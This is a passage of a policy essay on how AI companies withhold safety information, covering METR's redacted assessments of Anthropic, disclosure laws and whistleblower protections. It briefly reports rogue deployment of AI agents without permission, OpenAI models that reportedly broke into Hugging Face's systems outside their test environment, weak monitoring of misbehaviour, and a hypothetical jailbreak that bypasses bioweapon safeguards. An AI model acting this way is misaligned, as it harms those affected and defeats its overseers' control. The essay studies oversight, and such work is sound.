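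White (2026) replied on the day of the deadline and refused. She gave one general reason for all the redactions, that they covered highly commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious. White also accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

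Unusually, Anthropic was asking the public to believe a serious finding about itself while admitting that nobody else could easily check it. The finding was unflattering from a safety point of view, which makes it more believable than a reassuring one. But a claim of very rapid progress can also impress investors and customers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears.

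Byrne (2026) answered the same day with a narrower request. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with each other ahead of public safety.

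Byrne was right that White's reason does not cover his second request, because a competitor learns nothing from a document the committee keeps secret. Anthropic could still object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that politicians leak more than most people. Sharing with evaluators carries some of this risk too. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

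A better objection is that the committee might not understand what it read. METR's specialists found the evidence ambiguous after eleven weeks with it, and members of Parliament would need expert advisers to do any better. But unlike METR, the members do not need Anthropic's goodwill to do their next piece of work. With good advisers, the committee could at least check whether METR had summarised the evidence fairly and whether the redactions went further than the company's reason for them justified.

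The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. Mowshowitz supported the proposal, though he also praised the company for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if there would otherwise be no report.

### Four companies and one report

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a different danger, had far fewer redactions. It came out in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents working inside a company would run without its knowledge or permission. METR tested internal models and could read the reasoning that the models wrote out before they answered.

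METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's explanation, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control over what it wrote. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

The difference in subject is one likely reason for the contrast with November. To judge whether a company could lose control of its agents, a reader needs to know about permissions, safeguards and past incidents. These details may be embarrassing, but they would seldom help a competitor build a better model. Judging how fast a company's research is moving requires knowing what the research has achieved, which is what competitors want to learn. A report on several companies can also describe a weakness without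 naming the company that has it. This makes disclosure easier to negotiate, but customers and regulators then can't tell which company to press for a fix.

The terms of METR's other projects also varied. In September 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) published a short assessment of the model. METR drafted the text, and Anthropic could then review and edit it.

| Document | What METR worked from | What companies could do to the text | What happened |
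|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Approve or refuse disclosures of non-public evidence | No other important redactions, except where noted |
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access | Review and edit it | METR signed off on the final text |
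| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact it or veto it | No redactions and minor changes |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

Between September and November METR gained more freedom, but the public saw a smaller share of its reasons. In October METR's reviewers had read one document and could explain their objections without revealing much of it. In November METR had seen the company's research from the inside, so a larger share of what it knew was secret. If access keeps getting deeper while the rules on redaction stay the same, evaluators will become better informed, but their published arguments will be harder to check.

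### What a reviewer can do without power

METR's record compares well with the Cold War reviews. Kistiakowsky had a few days in Omaha, and the public heard nothing of his criticisms for years. METR publishes within months, says when it disagrees, and has caught real mistakes. Private material helped it discover two problems that public argument would not have revealed: Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked, and the August report had understated the company's own doubts.

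Other criticisms could have come from people outside METR. A sociologist could have criticized the survey, and an economist would probably have noticed that AI can speed up research long before it replaces researchers. METR made both criticisms, but it has few staff, and its own secrecy rules limit how many of them can help. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. Companies would be unlikely to share their secrets without such rules. But the rules create the same kind of compartments inside METR that kept nuclear analysts from checking each other's work. One METR researcher has described how many new considerations came up once a small group could finally talk to colleagues.

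METR also depends on the goodwill of the company it is reviewing. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this, but it cannot work on unreleased models and internal data without the companies' consent. It acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It deserves credit for saying so and for criticising redactions anyway, but nobody can measure how much an evaluator chooses to leave out.

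Staff can also have personal reasons to be lenient. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed the conflict, and a colleague who didn't share it checked that person's work. The problem will recur because the companies want to hire the few people who have the skills to evaluate these models.

Anthropic also decides what an evaluator looks into. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The division would be one of the plainest measures of how seriously a company takes safety, and dropping the check kept it from the public without any redaction.

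A company can turn away an evaluator altogether. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Three months later, in her refusal to Byrne's committee, White wrote that the company greatly valued its partnership with the British government. Both may be true, but a government can rely little on a partnership in which the company chooses when it is scrutinized.

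More evaluators would help with some of this. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Nobody can currently repeat METR's November assessment. Anthropic could change that without publishing its secrets by giving a second team the same interviews and data and letting it report whether it reached the same estimate. If the two teams disagreed, the public would learn how much the finding had depended on METR's reading of the evidence.

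## Who decides what AI companies withhold, and for what reasons

Anthropic alone decided how much of METR's November evidence the public could read, and other AI companies have much the same freedom to decide how much of what they know to disclose. Critics say that companies citing safety are often protecting their profits or reputations. This claim is hard to test because a company can have several motives at once and has often withheld the material that would reveal them.

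### Four motives for silence

A company may withhold information because it is an information hazard, competitors could use it, it would make the company look bad, or the company's lawyers think publication is risky. Only the first is strictly a safety reason, but the others can be legitimate. For example, Martinez, writing about California's disclosure law, points out that AI developers often license information from other firms under agreements that forbid them to reveal it.

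Each motive for withholding should lead to different behaviour. A company worried about a hazard will withhold flattering and unflattering results alike, show them to people who can fix the problem, and publish more once a fix exists. A company worried about competitors can still show the material to a regulator who keeps secrets, and has little reason to hide a method its rivals have already discovered. A legal objection should no longer apply once the lawsuit ends or the other party to a contract agrees to disclosure. A company protecting its reputation will hide bad news even when neither an attacker nor a competitor could use it.

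Outsiders could test for that last pattern without seeing anything dangerous. Suppose a company runs 40 safety tests, all equally hazardous to publish, and publishes 16 of the 20 results that make its models look good but only 6 of the 20 that make them look bad. If the company had ignored which results were flattering, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 200. An evaluator would need only a complete list of the tests and how each turned out, and could publish the totals. No company publishes such a list, so critics usually have to judge motives from individual cases.

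### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019, apparently mostly because it thought the model might be hazardous. In February it published a paper and a small version of the model, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained system). It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases it worked with outside researchers who studied how convincing the model's text was and how well software could detect it. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

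Some critics suspected that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity, since a model too dangerous to release makes a good news story. This is hard to rule out, because OpenAI did get a lot of attention. Fear of competitors is a poor explanation, because OpenAI published the method at the start and the whole model nine months later.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how OpenAI had assembled the training data. OpenAI gave "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that week that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later.

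The report's contents support his account. OpenAI described at length the harmful things that early versions of GPT-4 would do, which a company mainly worried about its image might have left out. It was most secretive about how to build the model, which a competitor would most like to know. But people who fear the spread of powerful AI would want to hide that too, so Sutskever's remark is better evidence than the pattern of omissions.

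The report also said OpenAI planned to give more details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This could have been a useful confidential review, but OpenAI did not name the advisers or promise to publish their advice.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 paper that proposes rules for documenting safety claims, scored eight influential papers for openness. The GPT-4 report and a paper on testing models each scored 0 out of 2 for transparency, though the sample was tiny and one person did most of the scoring. A paper can keep secrets and still meet the transparency standard if it lists what it withholds, justifies withholding it, explains who can get access and says when the decision will be reconsidered. OpenAI listed what it withheld and gave a one-line reason, but set no date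 or condition for reconsidering the decision.

### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made its internal review of papers stricter. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting. DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing and was changing its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere.

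DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers is openly about competition, but other reported decisions suggest concern for reputation. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats researchers' claims that the company held back work showing its own models doing worse than others, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The second claim is harder to interpret, because DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or may have feared that attackers would use the weaknesses. It would help to know whether DeepMind told OpenAI about them privately, as security researchers normally would.

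The rules may have driven some scientists away from DeepMind. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, told Nolan that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki thinks the publication rules contributed. This fits the Defense Science Board's complaint in 1970 that secret laboratories had trouble recruiting, but the evidence is weak. Staff also mentioned higher pay elsewhere and pressure to work on products. Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. It also keeps many secrets, yet it hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025.

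*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that a researcher had left partly for this reason. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. If *Wired*'s account is right, the company's most likely motive was to protect its reputation, since an estimate of job losses would not help a terrorist or a rival laboratory.

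Companies have also become less open in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. The 2025 edition used new questions and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models. The large companies in the Frontier Model Forum scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one.

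### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Companies can also withhold information by stopping the people who know it from talking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose company shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the case against secret AI projects, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

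Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Neither information hazards nor competition can justify such a promise, because a separate duty of confidentiality already protected OpenAI's secrets, and the promise covered even criticism that contained no secrets. Legal habit may partly explain the promise, since companies often ask for similar ones in return for severance pay, but threatening people with the loss of shares they had already earned was much harsher. The promise also made silence misleading, because outsiders could reasonably have thought that former safety researchers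 had no serious complaints, when some were not free to make any.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", six of them anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, support a culture of open criticism, and create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

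The obvious objection to the last request is the unilateralist's curse. If each of 1,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous secret should come out, the chance that at least one releases it is 63%. The letter reduced this risk by asking employees to use a confidential route first, if a good one existed, and by accepting that trade secrets deserve protection, so a worried employee would normally consult somebody else before going public.

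The California Legislature adopted part of this in *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). Developers of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, or use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway.

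The protection is narrower than the one proposed in the letter. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and managers or colleagues with power to investigate, but not to newspapers or outside scientists. That limit makes leaks of dangerous material less likely, but it leaves problems to be corrected by officials who may lack the time or knowledge to judge a technical warning.

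### What the law lets companies cut

SB 53 also limits what companies may redact from the safety documents they have to publish. Every developer covered by the law must publish a basic report on each new model. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments for each new model. A company may redact these documents only when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full text for five years.

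These grounds cover hazard, competition and some legal caution, but not reputation. A company that removes a passage because it is embarrassing breaks the law unless another ground applies. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets under the law, though it quoted one analyst who thought they were already doing most of what the law required.

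The redaction rule has two large gaps. First, nobody outside the company routinely sees the full text, so nobody can check that a passage described as a trade secret is one. The five-year rule preserves the evidence in case the attorney general sues, but the attorney general needs some reason to suspect the company. Second, large developers have to publish only summaries of their risk assessments. A company can leave an awkward finding out of a summary without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. The law does forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The redaction rule probably would not have applied to METR's November assessment, because no law required Anthropic to publish it.

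New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same redaction rule as California's law, according to Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that an earlier, stronger version would have let the state's attorney general read a company's original safety plan while the public saw a redacted one. Legislators changed the bill to match California's more closely. The final Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but contains no whistleblower protections. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up an enforcement team in November. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second Act that would require audits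 by independent, state-licensed auditors.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent annual audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement takes effect in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Companies must publish the auditor's report but may redact it first (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The Illinois attorney general, who can act on the report, also gets the redacted copy and so may not know what the company removed, although the auditor will.

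Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), AI companies disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to give their risk reports to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for advanced models, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. They also agree to keep detailed records of their models' design, tests and safeguards for the AI Office to inspect on request. But they need to publish only a summary of the risk reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and the publication rule does not require them to explain each removal.

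| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Begins January 2027 | Begins January 2027, audits in 2028 | In use, with enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Must the company explain redactions to the public? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not under the publication rule |
| Who else routinely sees the full text? | Nobody | Nobody | The auditor, from 2028 | The AI Office |
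| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff | No protection in the Act | Duties from 2027 | A confidential channel to the AI Office |

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can examine models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it. The Office sent companies its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

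Powers to demand information are useful only if the regulator knows what to ask about. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, operating outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face's systems on their own. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office could not yet punish anyone, but Benifei wanted it to be less passive once it could.

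AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory disclosure as the right first step, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems fair, but California and the EU have each adopted half of a good system, in which a company would give the regulator the full text and give the public a reason for every cut. The regulator could then say whether the reasons were true.

### A committee to judge dangerous results

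Such laws deal with official safety documents, but much of what companies know is in research papers that they may never have to publish. *Epistemic Norms*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, proposes a procedure for deciding which research results are too dangerous to release. A committee would meet for each proposed restriction and would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had not worked on the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. Research used to justify releasing a model would need a permanent board, like the ethics boards that approve medical experiments.

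The committee members would have to explain in writing who could misuse the result and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether removing details or limiting access would be enough. They would then choose full publication, publication with redactions, access for approved outsiders, or delayed release, and set a date or condition for reconsidering that choice. A public log would record the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the members' names. Anyone could object that the restriction was too broad or had lasted too long, or that the committee was not independent enough. A second committee, with at least half of its members new, would then decide.

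Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a sentence that, nine times out of ten, makes the company's most popular model ignore its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. She also finds an old message in which a tester reported a milder form of the fault before the model's release. The sentence is hazardous and the message is embarrassing, and the company wants to withhold both on safety grounds.

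The written questions separate the two quite well. The committee can easily say who would misuse the sentence, so it should withhold the sentence until the company has fixed the model. It might also delay publishing the success rate for a few weeks, since people who learned of such a reliable trick would go looking for it. But nobody can use the tester's message to attack anything, so the company could not complete the first part of the form for it. Under Navaie's rules, an incomplete form is a reason to refuse a restriction.

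The rule for choosing members works less well. Navaie lets a company replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but still requires a named outsider for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, and for more consequential claims. Our researcher has found almost the opposite, that a safeguard fails. Read literally, the rule would let the company treat her result as ordinary research and fill all three seats with its own employees. It would be safer if any result that reflected badly on the company automatically required an outside member whom the company had not chosen.

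The company could also avoid the committee. The procedure covers research findings, and a manager could say that the tester's message is a business record. If DeepMind's scientists described their situation correctly, an embarrassing paper may also never be approved for publication, so there would be no restriction to log and nobody outside the company would know to object. The researcher could report the danger to California's attorney general, but she would risk her job if she took the message to a newspaper.

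Navaie recognises that a company adopting these rules alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided. He suggests that conferences make the rules a condition of publication and that funders spend 5 to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute important claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a more modest plan for one of the largest AI conferences. Authors would list their safety claims and say how much evidence they were disclosing. In the second year, a confidential panel would examine the withheld evidence for at most five papers. This plan would be much easier to start, but it too would reach only companies that wanted to publish.

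### When helping a competitor is dangerous

Companies accused of disguising commercial secrecy as safety can reasonably reply that, if faster AI development is dangerous, a training method that would help competitors is both a trade secret and an information hazard. A company can honestly give both reasons for withholding it, and critics are wrong to assume that the commercial one must be the real one. Szilard likewise wanted to hide fission results because they would help other laboratories make progress.

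The reply justifies less secrecy than companies sometimes need it to. Publishing a more efficient training method would speed up competitors, but publishing a finding that the company's monitoring misses bad behaviour would hardly do so, and might make them more careful. The reply also doesn't justify refusing confidential access, as Byrne pointed out to Anthropic.

A company that believes in the hazard should also give something up because of it. It might use its lead to spend longer on safety before releasing a model, or support rules that would slow everyone down, including itself. If it uses the secret method as fast as it can and sells the results, it is still contributing to the acceleration it says it fears. It may answer that a careful company needs to stay ahead of careless ones. That could be true, but to judge that, outsiders would need to know how the company uses its lead, including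 how much computing power it devotes to safety.

If the hazard is real, there is also less reason to let the company alone decide what to withhold. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could enforce an agreement to limit dangerous AI research. Organisations doing high-risk work would submit results before publication to an outside authority, which would check them for restricted research. The paper cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Under such a system, a company that called a method too dangerous to publish could not then decide for itself how to profit from it.

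The Atomic Energy Commission used its authority over bomb secrets to get *Scientific American* to cut Bethe's article. An authority that can only forbid publication will tend to forbid too much, because officials get blamed for letting a dangerous paper through and almost never for blocking a useful one. A similar authority over AI companies would need an equal power to order publication when a company had withheld something embarrassing but not dangerous.
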